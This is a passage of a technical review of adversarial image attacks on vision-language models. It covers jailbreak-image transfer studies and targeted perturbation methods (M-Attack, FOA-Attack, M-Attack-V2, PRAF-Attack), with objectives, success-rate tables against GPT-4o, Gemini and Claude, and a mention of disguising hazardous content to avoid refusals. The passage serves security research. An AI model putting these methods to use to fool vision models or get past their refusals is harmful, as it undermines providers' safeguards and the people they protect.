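But the size of the space can't be the whole explanation. An attacker who may change each value of a 224-pixel image by at most 16 still has up to 33^150,528 images to choose from, or about 10^229,000. M-Attack searches a space of that size, and its images do transfer to GPT-4o. Adding models to an ensemble narrows the search only if the models share weaknesses and the optimiser tends to find those rather than a separate weakness in each of the eight models. The conjecture therefore depends on the example's invented premise that the models' weaknesses are unrelated, which the number of possible images doesn't establish. *Toward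 Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) later gave the proposed remedy some support by getting partial transfer from a single surrogate. It did this by constraining the image and relaxing the wording of the wanted answer.

### The role of the projector

The other conjecture comes from the two-stage model. Its projector went through a round of training alone before its language model began to change. Schaeffer and colleagues see this as equivalent to starting the projector from different values. They infer that the way a VLM passes the encoder's output to the language model is critical for transfer.

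The inference is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Two-stage training also leaves the language model with different final weights, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues' results seem at first to count against the inference. When they trained the language model further, plain images succeeded about half as often as before, and training the projector as well made almost no difference. Only changes to the encoder reduced success to zero.

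The two findings are compatible if transfer depends on how far the vectors that reach the language model have moved. A short round of further training may shift a finished projector only slightly, whereas two projectors trained separately from random starting values can end up far apart. A changed encoder would also move the vectors, even with the same projector. This is a guess, since neither group measured the vectors, but *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) later built a general account on a related idea.

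### The same failure without a separate encoder

Images might transfer better between models that have no join between encoder and language model, if that join were the only obstacle. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested Chameleon, an early-fusion model, in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. Chameleon converts a picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them the same way it processes words. Its developers trained it on pictures and text together from the start.

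This design makes the attack harder to compute. The model replaces each part of the picture with the nearest entry in its vocabulary, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The attacker therefore can't tell which changes would improve the attack. Rando and colleagues trained a small network to approximate this step smoothly and optimised their images through it. They set no limit on how much the picture could change.

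One image, optimised on 10 requests, made the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon give unsafe answers to 72.5% of 80 other harmful requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. The 30-billion-parameter Chameleon gave no unsafe answers when shown the same image. A version of LLaVA-1.6 gave unsafe answers to 10% of the requests with the image and 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request.

The 72.5% figure comes from tests in which the small network stood in for the real conversion step. In a separate test with one image per request, images of this type scored 70% with the stand-in and 0% on the same model without it, so their failure on other models is not surprising. Rando and colleagues also tried a stand-in that outputs probabilities over the vocabulary, which gives a fairer test. With the real conversion step, 47.5% of those images still worked on the attacked model, but they again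 scored 0% on the larger Chameleon and 10% on LLaVA.

Text attacks worked better than images on LLaVA. A GCG string optimised on the smaller Chameleon with 10 requests raised LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers from 8.8% to 41.3%, but a string optimised with 20 requests left it at 7.5%. On the larger Chameleon, no string produced a rate above 6.3%. The comparison supports the view that text jailbreaks transfer more readily than image jailbreaks, but not that they transfer reliably.

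### What this optimiser could have missed

Schaeffer and colleagues write that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". Images that jailbreak many models certainly exist, since each of their three ensembles produced one that worked on eight different VLMs at once. They failed to find one that also works on a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have, but that result depends on their search method as much as on the models.

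The search method was basic. It followed the gradient of the loss, with no limit on the changes to the image and none of the random transformations that attackers of classifiers use to reduce overfitting. Schaeffer and colleagues say that they lacked the computing power for more sophisticated attacks and that their findings "might have been significantly different" with another way of optimising. Earlier results from description attacks give reason to take this seriously. AttackVLM, which is about as basic, and AnyAttack both began with CLIP, but AnyAttack did far better. Someone who had tested only AttackVLM could have wrongly concluded that CLIP is useless as a surrogate.

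Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, used a basic optimiser to make a jailbreak image on LLaVA-1.5 and then altered the model's weights. A change of only 0.0002 was enough to make the image fail. This would help to explain why images stopped working on later versions of the same model, since further training also changes the weights. They also removed coarse and fine patterns from the image at different points in the optimisation. Around step 200, the attack depended mostly on coarse patterns, which carry most of a picture's recognisable content. By step 750, removing one narrow band of fine detail could make it fail.

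Schaeffer and colleagues ran 50,000 steps, so their final images may have been extreme cases of this. Stopping earlier would probably not have helped, because they tracked the scores during the optimisation and report no transfer from the ensembles. The lack of a limit on pixel changes may also have hurt. Even on the attacked model itself, Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak images succeeded on only 64% of new requests without a limit, compared with 92% when no pixel value could change by more than 16.

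Random variation of about 10 points in the study's measurements could have hidden weak transfer of the kind Qi and colleagues saw between some pairs of models. The study also included no commercial assistants and only fairly small language models. But the null result held for 30 surrogates, three datasets and two kinds of starting image, and Rando and colleagues reached it independently on a different architecture. Someone who optimises a jailbreak image in the plain way on open VLMs should expect it to fail on any model that isn't a near-copy. In October 2026, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still listed limited transfer among the main weaknesses of existing jailbreak images.

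## Three CLIP encoders against GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude in 2025

Jailbreak images made on whole VLMs kept failing on other models, but attacks that change how a model describes an image improved sharply. In March 2025, Li and colleagues published M-Attack, which matches one picture to another in embedding space. They acknowledge that this approach was not new. M-Attack differs from AttackVLM in comparing random crops instead of whole pictures and in using three CLIP encoders at once (B/16, B/32 and a g/14 trained on LAION).

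### How cropping builds up detail

At each step, the attacker cuts a new random rectangle out of the altered image and another out of the chosen picture, enlarges both to full size and runs them through the three encoders. The attacker then changes the pixels inside the first rectangle so that its embeddings move closer to those of the second. The small changes from all the steps add up to a single perturbation.

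With x for the original image, y for the chosen one, δ for the alteration and f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the encoders, the attacker tries to make

⅓ Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(S(x + δ)), fⱼ(T(y)) )

as large as possible while keeping every entry of δ within ε. S and T are the two crops, drawn afresh at each step. If both always returned the whole picture, this would be AttackVLM's image-to-image objective with three encoders.

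Li and colleagues argue that the crops should overlap but also vary. Overlap means successive steps change the same content, so the changes build on one another. Variation brings in new parts of the picture, which adds detail and keeps the perturbation from turning into uniform noise. They state both properties as formulas, but the formula for variation only requires two crops together to cover at least as much area as either alone. Any two regions satisfy that, so the case for variation depends on the experiments.

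Large crops provide the overlap automatically, because two regions that each cover more than half of a picture must share some of it. They also include the centre more often than the edges. If every crop is 80% of the picture's width and height and is placed at random, the middle 60% in each direction lies inside every crop, while a pixel 2% in from two edges lies inside only one crop in a hundred. Heatmaps of M-Attack's perturbations do show the changes concentrated near the centre.

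Cropping and enlarging the image at each step may also explain why the images transfer. It resizes the picture's content and moves it relative to the encoder's fixed patch grid, so a pattern that works only at one exact position loses its effect at the next step. Patterns that keep working at many positions and sizes are more likely to resemble real objects, which another model would also recognise.

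Zhao and colleagues, a group that includes several of M-Attack's creators, later found that the crops reinforce each other less than this account suggests. They compared the directions in which two crops of the same altered image would push the pixels they share. Even when the crops shared 60% of their area, the cosine similarity of the two directions was below 0.1. When the target crop also changed at each step, the similarity was close to zero. They attribute the low similarity partly to the patch grid and partly to the target crops, which keep changing the goal.

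Steps can add up even when their directions are nearly unrelated. As an invented example, suppose that each step's direction combines a part common to all steps, with length 1, and a random part with length 4.4. Two such directions have a similarity of about 0.05. After 400 steps, the common parts add up to a length of 400, while the random parts largely cancel and come to about 4.4 × √400 = 88. This is only a rough picture, because the real attack clips its changes and its directions shift as the image changes.

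M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues' successor to M-Attack, speeds up the cancelling by averaging several crops at each step. It also replaces the drastic target crops with milder changes and a few related pictures. With a fourth encoder, it made GPT-4o name all of the chosen picture's keywords in 40% of attempts, compared with 13% for M-Attack.

Li and colleagues also sketch a proof that matching parts of pictures can achieve a lower alignment cost than matching whole pictures. They assume that parts of the altered image already have close counterparts in the chosen image. Even if this holds, a lower cost on the surrogate would not by itself explain better transfer.

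### Success rates on eight commercial models

The main test used 100 pairs of images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with ε = 16. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table comes from the judge, at the lenient threshold of 0.3, and the other columns give the keyword matching rate.

| Target model | ASR | A quarter of keywords | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
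| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0, reasoning version | 81% | 78% | 59% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7, reasoning version | 35% | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The differences between companies are far too large to be chance, but most of the differences between models from the same company could be. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 29% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 39%, so we can't tell from this test whether Claude 3.7 is more vulnerable than Claude 3.5. The figure for Claude 3.5 also slightly overstates the attack's success, because Li and colleagues tried several optimisation settings and used one that suited this model. With the setting they used elsewhere, the rate was 26%.

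Models that reason before they answer did no better than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place in text, after the same vision components have misread the picture. This explanation fits the results, but the design of these models is secret, so outsiders can't check it directly.

The judge passed at least 13 of GPT-4o's 100 answers even though they contained fewer than a quarter of the keywords. The strictest keyword test, by contrast, is too strict. Even a model shown the chosen picture itself might well mention the child and the cake but leave out "eating", so 100% is not a realistic ceiling. The middle column is probably the fairest measure. It suggests that the attack conveys the main content of the chosen picture about half the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, and less than a fifth of the time on Claude 3.5.

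### A thousand pairs and a stricter judge

Labelling a thousand pictures with keywords would have taken too long, so for a larger test Li and colleagues varied the judge's threshold instead.

| Lowest score that counts as success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% | 41.9% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
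| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0% |

The success rate at the usual threshold of 0.3 fell from 95% to 87% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 19% on Claude 3.5, so the original hundred pairs seem to have been easier than average. Raising the threshold lowers the rate much more. About a quarter of all attempts on GPT-4o scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which on the judge's scale means a shared theme but not the same subject. On Claude 3.5, more than 70% of the successes scored in this range.

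M-Attack's advantage over AnyAttack also depends on the threshold. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded twice as often at 0.3 and more than seven times as often at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack was slightly ahead at 0.3, with 21.1%, and M-Attack was slightly ahead at 0.5, with 5.5% against 4.6%. The large improvement M-Attack is known for is therefore on GPT and Gemini, not Claude.

Other researchers have reproduced these numbers closely. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, ran M-Attack on a thousand pairs with target pictures from another collection. On GPT-4o they measured 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3 and 60.3% at 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) gives 22.4% at 0.8 and 6.4% at 0.9. The attack does succeed on GPT-4o, but its success rate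 depends on the threshold chosen.

### Smaller perturbation budgets

M-Attack needs less room than its predecessors, at least on GPT-4o. The table gives the ASR on the original hundred pairs.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| ε = 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| ε = 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

Halving the budget ε from 16 to 8 hardly changed the stricter scores on GPT-4o. The share of answers with half the keywords fell from 54% to 50%, and the share with all of them from 13% to 12%. On Gemini, the share with half the keywords fell from 53% to 32%. At ε = 4 the attack was weak on every model, though it still did much better than AnyAttack on GPT-4o.

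With a budget of ε = 16, M-Attack also changed pixel values less than the other attacks did, by an average of about 8, compared with about 12 for AnyAttack and 15 for SSA-CWA. Its cropping probably explains part of the difference, because pixels near the edges receive few updates and conflicting steps partly cancel out.

### What happens without the crops or the ensemble

Li and colleagues compared four ways of matching the pictures to find out which part of the method matters. They cropped both, only the altered image, only the chosen picture, or neither. Cropping both worked about as well as cropping only the altered image. Most attacks failed when the altered image was left whole, whether or not the chosen picture was cropped.

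Matching the whole of one picture to the whole of the other gave the highest similarity between them on the surrogate encoders but the lowest success rate on the target models. The same reversal occurred with AttackVLM's caption matching.

Li and colleagues then replaced the crops with other random changes. Rotating or shifting the altered image gave decent results, while changing its colours gave much worse ones. Like cropping, rotating and shifting cut off part of the image and move the rest across the patch grid, which changing the colours doesn't do. So in these tests, random changes were only enough if they varied the image's position.

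Crop size also mattered. When each crop covered 10% to 40% of the picture, so that crops often didn't overlap, the ASR fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o, from 78% to 63% on Gemini, and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5. Overlap seems to help on GPT-4o and Gemini and to be essential on Claude. Li and colleagues conclude that Claude responds more to the consistent overall content of a picture and the other two more to its details, although success rates alone can't establish how a closed model processes an image.

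Attacking a single encoder instead of three cut the success rate and the keyword scores by about 40%. Li and colleagues report that cropping and the ensemble together gain more than the sum of their separate gains. The most important encoder depends on the target. Removing g/14 lowered the success rate on GPT-4o to 66%, while on Claude 3.5 removing B/32 did the most damage, lowering the rate from 26% to 3%. The choice of optimiser mattered less, at least on GPT-4o, where two alternatives reached success rates of 93% and 95%.

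Jia and colleagues' results with AttackVLM, which matches whole pictures on a single encoder, conflict with this account. With g/14 as the surrogate and a threshold of 0.3, they report success rates of 70% on GPT-4o and 56% on Gemini 2.0. Li and colleagues had found 2% and 1% with the same encoder and budget. Different pictures can't plausibly explain such a gap, so the two groups must have run different versions of the attack. Perhaps Jia and colleagues, who built on M-Attack, kept its random crops when they ran AttackVLM. Their version would then be M-Attack with one encoder, for which 70% would be about right. This is a guess. If they did match whole pictures, cropping matters much less than Li and colleagues believe.

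### Matching the patches as well

M-Attack compares summary embeddings, although the language model in a typical open VLM receives the patch vectors. Jia and colleagues' attack, FOA-Attack, matches both the summary embeddings and the patch vectors. It keeps M-Attack's crops and three encoders and adds a second term to the objective.

Many of a picture's patch vectors are nearly the same, as in a stretch of sky. FOA-Attack therefore sorts them into a few clusters and represents each by its average. It then has to decide which cluster of the altered image should imitate which cluster of the chosen picture. For this it uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. The cost C of pairing two clusters is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and the attacker minimises

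1 − cos(summary embeddings) + η Σ C(a, b) π(a, b)

where η sets the weight of the second term and π(a, b) is the share of cluster a that the plan assigns to cluster b. The plan must use every cluster on both sides in full.

Suppose the chosen picture has a "cake" cluster and a "child" cluster. The altered image also has two clusters. The first is at a distance of 0.2 from the cake and 0.3 from the child, and the second is at 0.4 and 0.9. If each were matched to its nearest counterpart, both would move toward the cake and neither toward the child. Optimal transport requires a match for both the cake and the child. Pairing the first cluster with the cake and the second with the child gives a total distance of 1.1, while the reverse gives 0.7. The attacker uses the pairing with the smaller total and adjusts the pixels to reduce its two distances.

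FOA-Attack also adjusts each encoder's weight during the optimisation. An encoder gets less weight when its loss is falling quickly, so the easiest encoder to optimise against doesn't dominate the result.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on a thousand pairs with a threshold of 0.5.

| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 45% | 53% |
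| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 | 9% | 16% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open) | 68% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 53% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B (open) | 21% | 35% |

The share of GPT-4o answers containing all keywords rose from 13% to 27%. Both attacks did worse on Gemma, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, than on GPT-4o or Gemini, so being small and open does not make a model an easier target.

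Part of FOA-Attack's lead comes from a second attempt, which it makes with more clusters if the first fails. In a test on 100 pairs against GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded 73% of the time, while FOA-Attack succeeded 76% of the time with one attempt and 81% with a second allowed. The three-point lead on a single attempt could be chance, and M-Attack was not given a second. Allowing the second attempt raised FOA-Attack's computing time from 113 to 217 minutes. It also requires access to the target model if the attacker learns of a failure from that model's answer.

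The ablations don't show clearly what the patches contribute either. Removing the patch term lowered the rate on GPT-4o from 81% to 76%, and removing the summary term lowered it to 78%. The same group provided better evidence in a later paper, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested both attacks with the same five surrogates and a thousand pairs. FOA-Attack led M-Attack by an average of 5 points on six newer commercial models. In the group's improved version of the attack, removing the patch term lowered the rate by 16 points.

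That paper also identifies a weakness in the transport plan, which has to use every cluster and so pairs some that match poorly, such as a patch of background and a face. The attacker then works towards a resemblance that may exist only in the surrogate. Letting the plan leave out poorly matched clusters gained another 4 points.

FOA-Attack had its largest advantage when Jia and colleagues cleaned the images first. ComDefend, a network that compresses and rebuilds a picture to remove perturbations, reduced M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o to below 10%, while FOA-Attack still reached 61%.

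The extra detail doesn't make the perturbation reusable. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) shows a FOA-Attack perturbation that made a model identify a cat in the picture it was made for but failed when added to another picture, because it relied on shadows in the first one.

### Other tasks than captioning

All of these results come from asking a model to describe a picture. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu et al., 2025) also tests object recognition and questions about pictures on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Its attack, like AnyAttack's training, uses a contrastive loss, which rewards closeness to the wanted content and distance from other content.

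The range of tasks matters because a description can count as a success even if it only loosely matches the attacker's target, whereas the answer to a question may depend on a single detail. Hu and colleagues found that attacks transferred on all three kinds of task, and that some perturbations worked on many different images. Their examples include making hazardous content look safe. The attacker then doesn't have to overcome a model's refusal to help with something harmful, because the model doesn't recognize the content as hazardous.

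## Patch size, encoder size and resolution of the surrogate

The encoders in an ensemble contribute differently to the attack. When Li and colleagues dropped B/32 from M-Attack, the attack nearly stopped working on Claude 3.5, while the much larger g/14 made a big difference on GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues studied this more systematically while building M-Attack-V2. They measured how well images made on each of ten encoders transferred to the other nine, then tried pairs and sets of four encoders on commercial assistants.

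### Transfer from one CLIP encoder to another

In the first test, Zhao and colleagues altered 1,000 images to match chosen pictures on one encoder, then measured how similar each pair was on each of the other encoders. The table gives their results for six CLIP encoders, three trained by OpenAI and three versions retrained on LAION.

| Attacked encoder | L/14 | L/14 (LAION) | B/16 | B/16 (LAION) | B/32 | B/32 (LAION) |
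|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | – | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| L/14 (LAION) | 0.44 | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| B/16 | 0.44 | 0.43 | – | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| B/16 (LAION) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 | – | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| B/32 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | 0.49 |
| B/32 (LAION) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | – |

Unrelated pictures can have more similar embeddings in one encoder than in another, and the test has no baseline for unaltered images. Comparing numbers within a column is therefore safer than comparing them across a row.

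Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer is hardest between encoders with different patch sizes. The two B/32 columns support this. OpenAI trained its B/16 and B/32 on the same pictures, and the two are almost equal in size, so they differ in little except patch size. Images made on OpenAI's B/32 reach a similarity of 0.49 on LAION's B/32, while those made on OpenAI's B/16 reach only 0.27. Images made on LAION's B/32 and B/16 reach 0.58 and 0.39 on OpenAI's B/32.

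The penalty almost disappears when images go from an encoder with large patches to one with small patches. On LAION's B/16, images made on OpenAI's B/32 do as well as images made on OpenAI's B/16 (0.53). One possible reason for the asymmetry is that a 32-pixel patch covers four 16-pixel patches, so a shape big enough to register in the large patch also shows up in the small ones, while details that fit inside a small patch may get lost in a large one. Li and colleagues similarly found that perturbations had finer detail when they came from encoders with 14- or 16-pixel patches and better overall structure when they came from B/32.

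Bigger encoders were not better surrogates here. The image encoder in OpenAI's L/14 has three and a half times as many parameters as the one in B/16, yet L/14 is the weakest surrogate in every column where it appears. LAION's L/14 does much better, so the training data matter too. Among three sizes of DINOv2, all with 14-pixel patches, the largest also transferred worst.

### Pairs of encoders against commercial assistants

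Similarity on another CLIP encoder is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, so Zhao and colleagues ran their attack with pairs of encoders with the same patch size and showed the resulting images to three assistants. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at a judge threshold of 0.3.

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two B/32 encoders | 79% | 70% | 59% |
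| Two B/16 encoders | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two larger encoders with 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |

The pairs in the top two rows differ in little besides patch size, because each has one encoder from OpenAI and one retrained on LAION, all of about the same size. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches lowers the attack's score by 54 points on Claude and raises it by 32 on Gemini. The keyword scores follow the same pattern. Claude's answers contained half of the keywords in 29% of attempts with the B/32 pair, 10% with the B/16 pair and 2% with the 14-pixel pair.

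Encoder size, patch size and possibly training data all change at once in the bottom row, so its low score on Claude can't be attributed to any one of them. Larger encoders alone don't guarantee a more successful attack, since the 14-pixel pair has many times more parameters than the B/16 pair but scores about the same on GPT-4o and Gemini.

Images made on B/32 also work well on B/16, so the transfer table gives little reason to infer that Claude cuts pictures into 32-pixel patches. Claude may also resize a picture before encoding it, in which case its patches would not match the surrogate's anyway. Perhaps Claude depends more on large shapes than the other two assistants do, as Li and colleagues suspected from their cropping tests.

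The study also names its encoders inconsistently. The transfer table includes an L/14 trained on LAION, but the study's list of models has only two larger encoders, H/14 and G/14, in its place. In the pair test, the letter L seems to stand for LAION in some labels and may stand for "large" in another. It is also unclear which large encoder the final attack uses. The study's list points to G/14, with 2.54 billion parameters, but *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* says that M-Attack-V2 uses the smaller g/14. These problems do not affect the comparison between B/16 and B/32, but they make the study a poor guide to the effect of encoder size.

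### What mixing patch sizes adds

An attacker who doesn't know which assistant will receive the image can combine encoders with different patch sizes. Zhao and colleagues kept the two B/32 encoders and added two others.

| Added to the two B/32 encoders | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Both B/16 encoders | 99% | 68% | 90% |
| LAION's B/16 and G/14 | 99% | 73% | 93% |
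| OpenAI's B/16 and G/14 | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Adding the finer encoders raises the results on GPT-4o and Gemini to at least 90%, while those on Claude stay roughly the same as with the B/32 pair alone. Three more sets, in which a DINOv2 encoder replaced one of the others, gave similar results on GPT-4o and Gemini and slightly lower ones on Claude (59% to 65%). All the sets include both B/32 encoders, so the experiment can't show how well a mixture with one or neither would work on Claude.

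Zhao and colleagues chose the last set for M-Attack-V2 based on its scores on these same assistants, so its results are probably slightly inflated. Its advantage is clearest in the strictest keyword test, where GPT-4o named everything in the chosen picture in 40% of attempts, compared with 26% for the set of four base-sized encoders. The set that includes the same large encoder, G/14, and LAION's B/16 reached only 23%, so a large encoder can help, but not dependably. The four base-sized encoders, each with fewer than 90 million parameters in its image half, achieve most of the last set's success rate.

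Mixing patch sizes probably helps because it rules out patterns that depend on one grid. In an image 224 pixels wide, the borders of 14-pixel and 16-pixel patches coincide only at the edges and in the middle, and those of 14-pixel and 32-pixel patches only at the edges. A pattern that depends on one encoder's patch borders therefore won't line up with another's. Large patches also contribute shapes to the perturbation, while small ones contribute detail.

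It is less clear why large encoders perform worse than expected as surrogates. Zhao and colleagues compare the encoders' attention maps. In the encoders they selected, attention concentrates on the main object, while in some they rejected, it is spread over scattered regions. They did not test whether this difference causes better transfer.

### Why overlapping crops disagree

The patch grid also causes problems within a single encoder. It helps explain why the gradients of M-Attack's overlapping crops are nearly orthogonal (at right angles) even where the crops share pixels. A gradient gives, for each pixel value, how much the similarity would change if that value rose slightly.

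Suppose the second crop is shifted four pixels to the right of the first. With 16-pixel patches, a quarter of the pixels in each patch now fall in the neighbouring patch. The rest stay in the same patch but change position within it, so the encoder's linear map multiplies them by different weights. Every patch vector therefore changes, and so does the gradient across the whole image.

The gradients are also spiky, with a few very large values among many small ones, so a small shift can further reduce their cosine similarity. For example, the gradients (0, 9, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 9, 0) for the same row of four pixels contain the same spike, moved by one pixel, but their cosine similarity is 0.

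For comparison, Zhao and colleagues show gradients from ResNet-50, an older type of network that slides small filters over the image and has no patches. Its gradient pattern stays much the same between two overlapping crops. This fits the explanation, although ResNet-50 also differs from a vision transformer in other ways.

M-Attack also crops the target picture, so the goal changes with each new crop. If the picture shows a child with a cake, one step may aim at the child's face and the next at part of the tablecloth.

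### Averaging ten crops

M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients of K random crops at each step, and steadies the goal with milder changes and a few related pictures, which come from a public collection. With S₁ to S_K for the crops, y for the slightly changed target and z₁ to z_M for the related pictures, the attacker makes

(1/K) Σₖ [ cos( f(Sₖ(x + δ)), f(y) ) + (λ/M) Σₘ cos( f(Sₖ(x + δ)), f(zₘ) ) ]

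as large as possible, averaged over the encoders. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the related pictures count. The attack also keeps a running average of the gradients from earlier steps, so that directions which keep coming back gain weight.

Zhao and colleagues give a bound on the noise that remains after averaging. Let μ be the mean gradient over all possible crops, σ² the average squared distance between one crop's gradient and μ, and ρ the average correlation between the deviations of two crops. Then

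variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ²

For K = 10 and uncorrelated deviations, the bound is 0.1σ², so the typical error is about 32% of the error with one crop. With a correlation of 0.05, the bound is 0.1σ² + 0.9 × 0.05σ² = 0.145σ². Using 100 crops would lower it only to about 0.06σ², and it would stay above 0.05σ² for any number of crops.

The correlation term is probably unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as the direction the crops share, but that direction is μ, which they have already subtracted. If the attacker draws the crops independently, as M-Attack-V2 seems to do, the products of their deviations from μ average to zero and the variance is exactly σ²/K. Averaging would then reduce the variance more than the bound implies.

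The measurements roughly fit this simpler formula. If the noise σ² is 40 times the squared length of μ, the gradients of two steps should have a similarity of 1/(1 + 40), or about 0.02, with one crop. Averaging ten crops cuts the ratio from 40 to 4, which raises the similarity to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Zhao and colleagues measured almost zero for M-Attack and around 0.2 for M-Attack-V2. The match is only approximate because M-Attack-V2 also made the target more stable.

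Their second argument for the related pictures assumes that changing a picture by some amount moves its embedding by at most L times as much. A drastic crop that changes the picture by a on average then moves the goal by at most La on average. If a related picture's embedding lies within r of the target's, a mild change of size b leaves it at most Lb + r away. The second limit is smaller if r is small enough, but comparing upper limits doesn't show which goal actually moves less.

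Increasing the number of crops from 5 to 40 raised the attack success rate on two GPT-6 models from about 61% to 70%. Using eight times as many crops cuts the variance of the gradient to an eighth, so noisy gradients can't be the main reason the remaining attempts fail.

The effect of each component is harder to determine. On GPT-6 Luna, the complete attack had an ASR of 58%, which fell to 44% without the averaging and to 32% without both the averaging and the related pictures. But the complete attack scored 76% in the study's main comparison, apparently with the same settings, so the 14-point drop from removing the averaging could be ordinary variation between runs.

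Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500. But M-Attack-V2 uses ten crops per step, so its 100 steps use 1,000 crops, twice as many as M-Attack uses in 500 steps. The computing time they give for M-Attack-V2, 24 seconds per image compared with 22 for M-Attack, is for a version with only two crops per step.

### Starting from a coarse target

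The progressive-resolution attack, PRAF-Attack, shrinks the chosen picture to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it again to 224 by 224, so that each remaining pixel becomes a block four pixels wide. The attacker first matches this coarse version, then one made from 112 by 112 pixels, and the original only in the last third of the steps. The coarse target is meant to fix the overall layout first, because full detail at the start may draw the search towards patterns that suit only the surrogate.

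Two further parts of PRAF-Attack concern the inside of the encoders. M-Attack uses only the final summary embedding, while PRAF-Attack also matches vectors from a few intermediate layers. To choose them, it computes the gradient that would result from matching the average patch vector at each layer, then ranks the layers by how closely this gradient agrees with the one from the final embeddings:

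score of a layer = cos( g_final, g_layer )

It takes layers spaced out in the ranking, because neighbouring layers hold much the same information. Within each layer, it compares the patches of the two pictures position by position and ignores the worst matches, so that a patch of sky in one picture isn't made to resemble a face in the same place in the other. FOA-Attack solves this problem with optimal transport, which takes much longer to compute.

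The coarse-to-fine schedule is a minor part of the method. The table gives the ASR at a threshold of 0.5 on 100 image pairs.

| Version of PRAF-Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-13B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92% | 94% | 69% | 76% | 76% |
| Full resolution throughout | 88% | 93% | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| All patches kept | 86% | 90% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
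| No choice of intermediate layers | 77% | 90% | 36% | 51% | 60% |

Starting coarse improves results by 1 to 7 points in all five comparisons, though any one of these gains could be due to chance. The choice of intermediate layers has a much larger effect, especially on GPT-5.4.

Removing fine detail may not fully explain why the coarse start helps. In a test on four open models, PRAF-Attack worked best when it shrank and enlarged the picture by copying pixels, and did worse with smoother methods that average neighbouring pixels. But copying pixels gives every block hard edges, which add fine detail. If the benefit came only from removing detail, smooth resizing should have worked at least as well.

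PRAF-Attack's lead over earlier attacks is partly due to its surrogates, which include two models besides the three CLIP encoders. When M-Attack-V2 used the same five surrogates, PRAF-Attack was still 6 to 10 points ahead on each of six open models. That comparison did not include commercial assistants.

### Frequencies across patches and across pixels

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, separate coarse from fine with mathematics instead of resizing. Their attack, FRA-Attack, uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of slow and fast waves. For N patch vectors e₀ to e_(N−1), the wave with index k has the strength

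F_k = Σₙ eₙ cos( π(n + ½)k / N )

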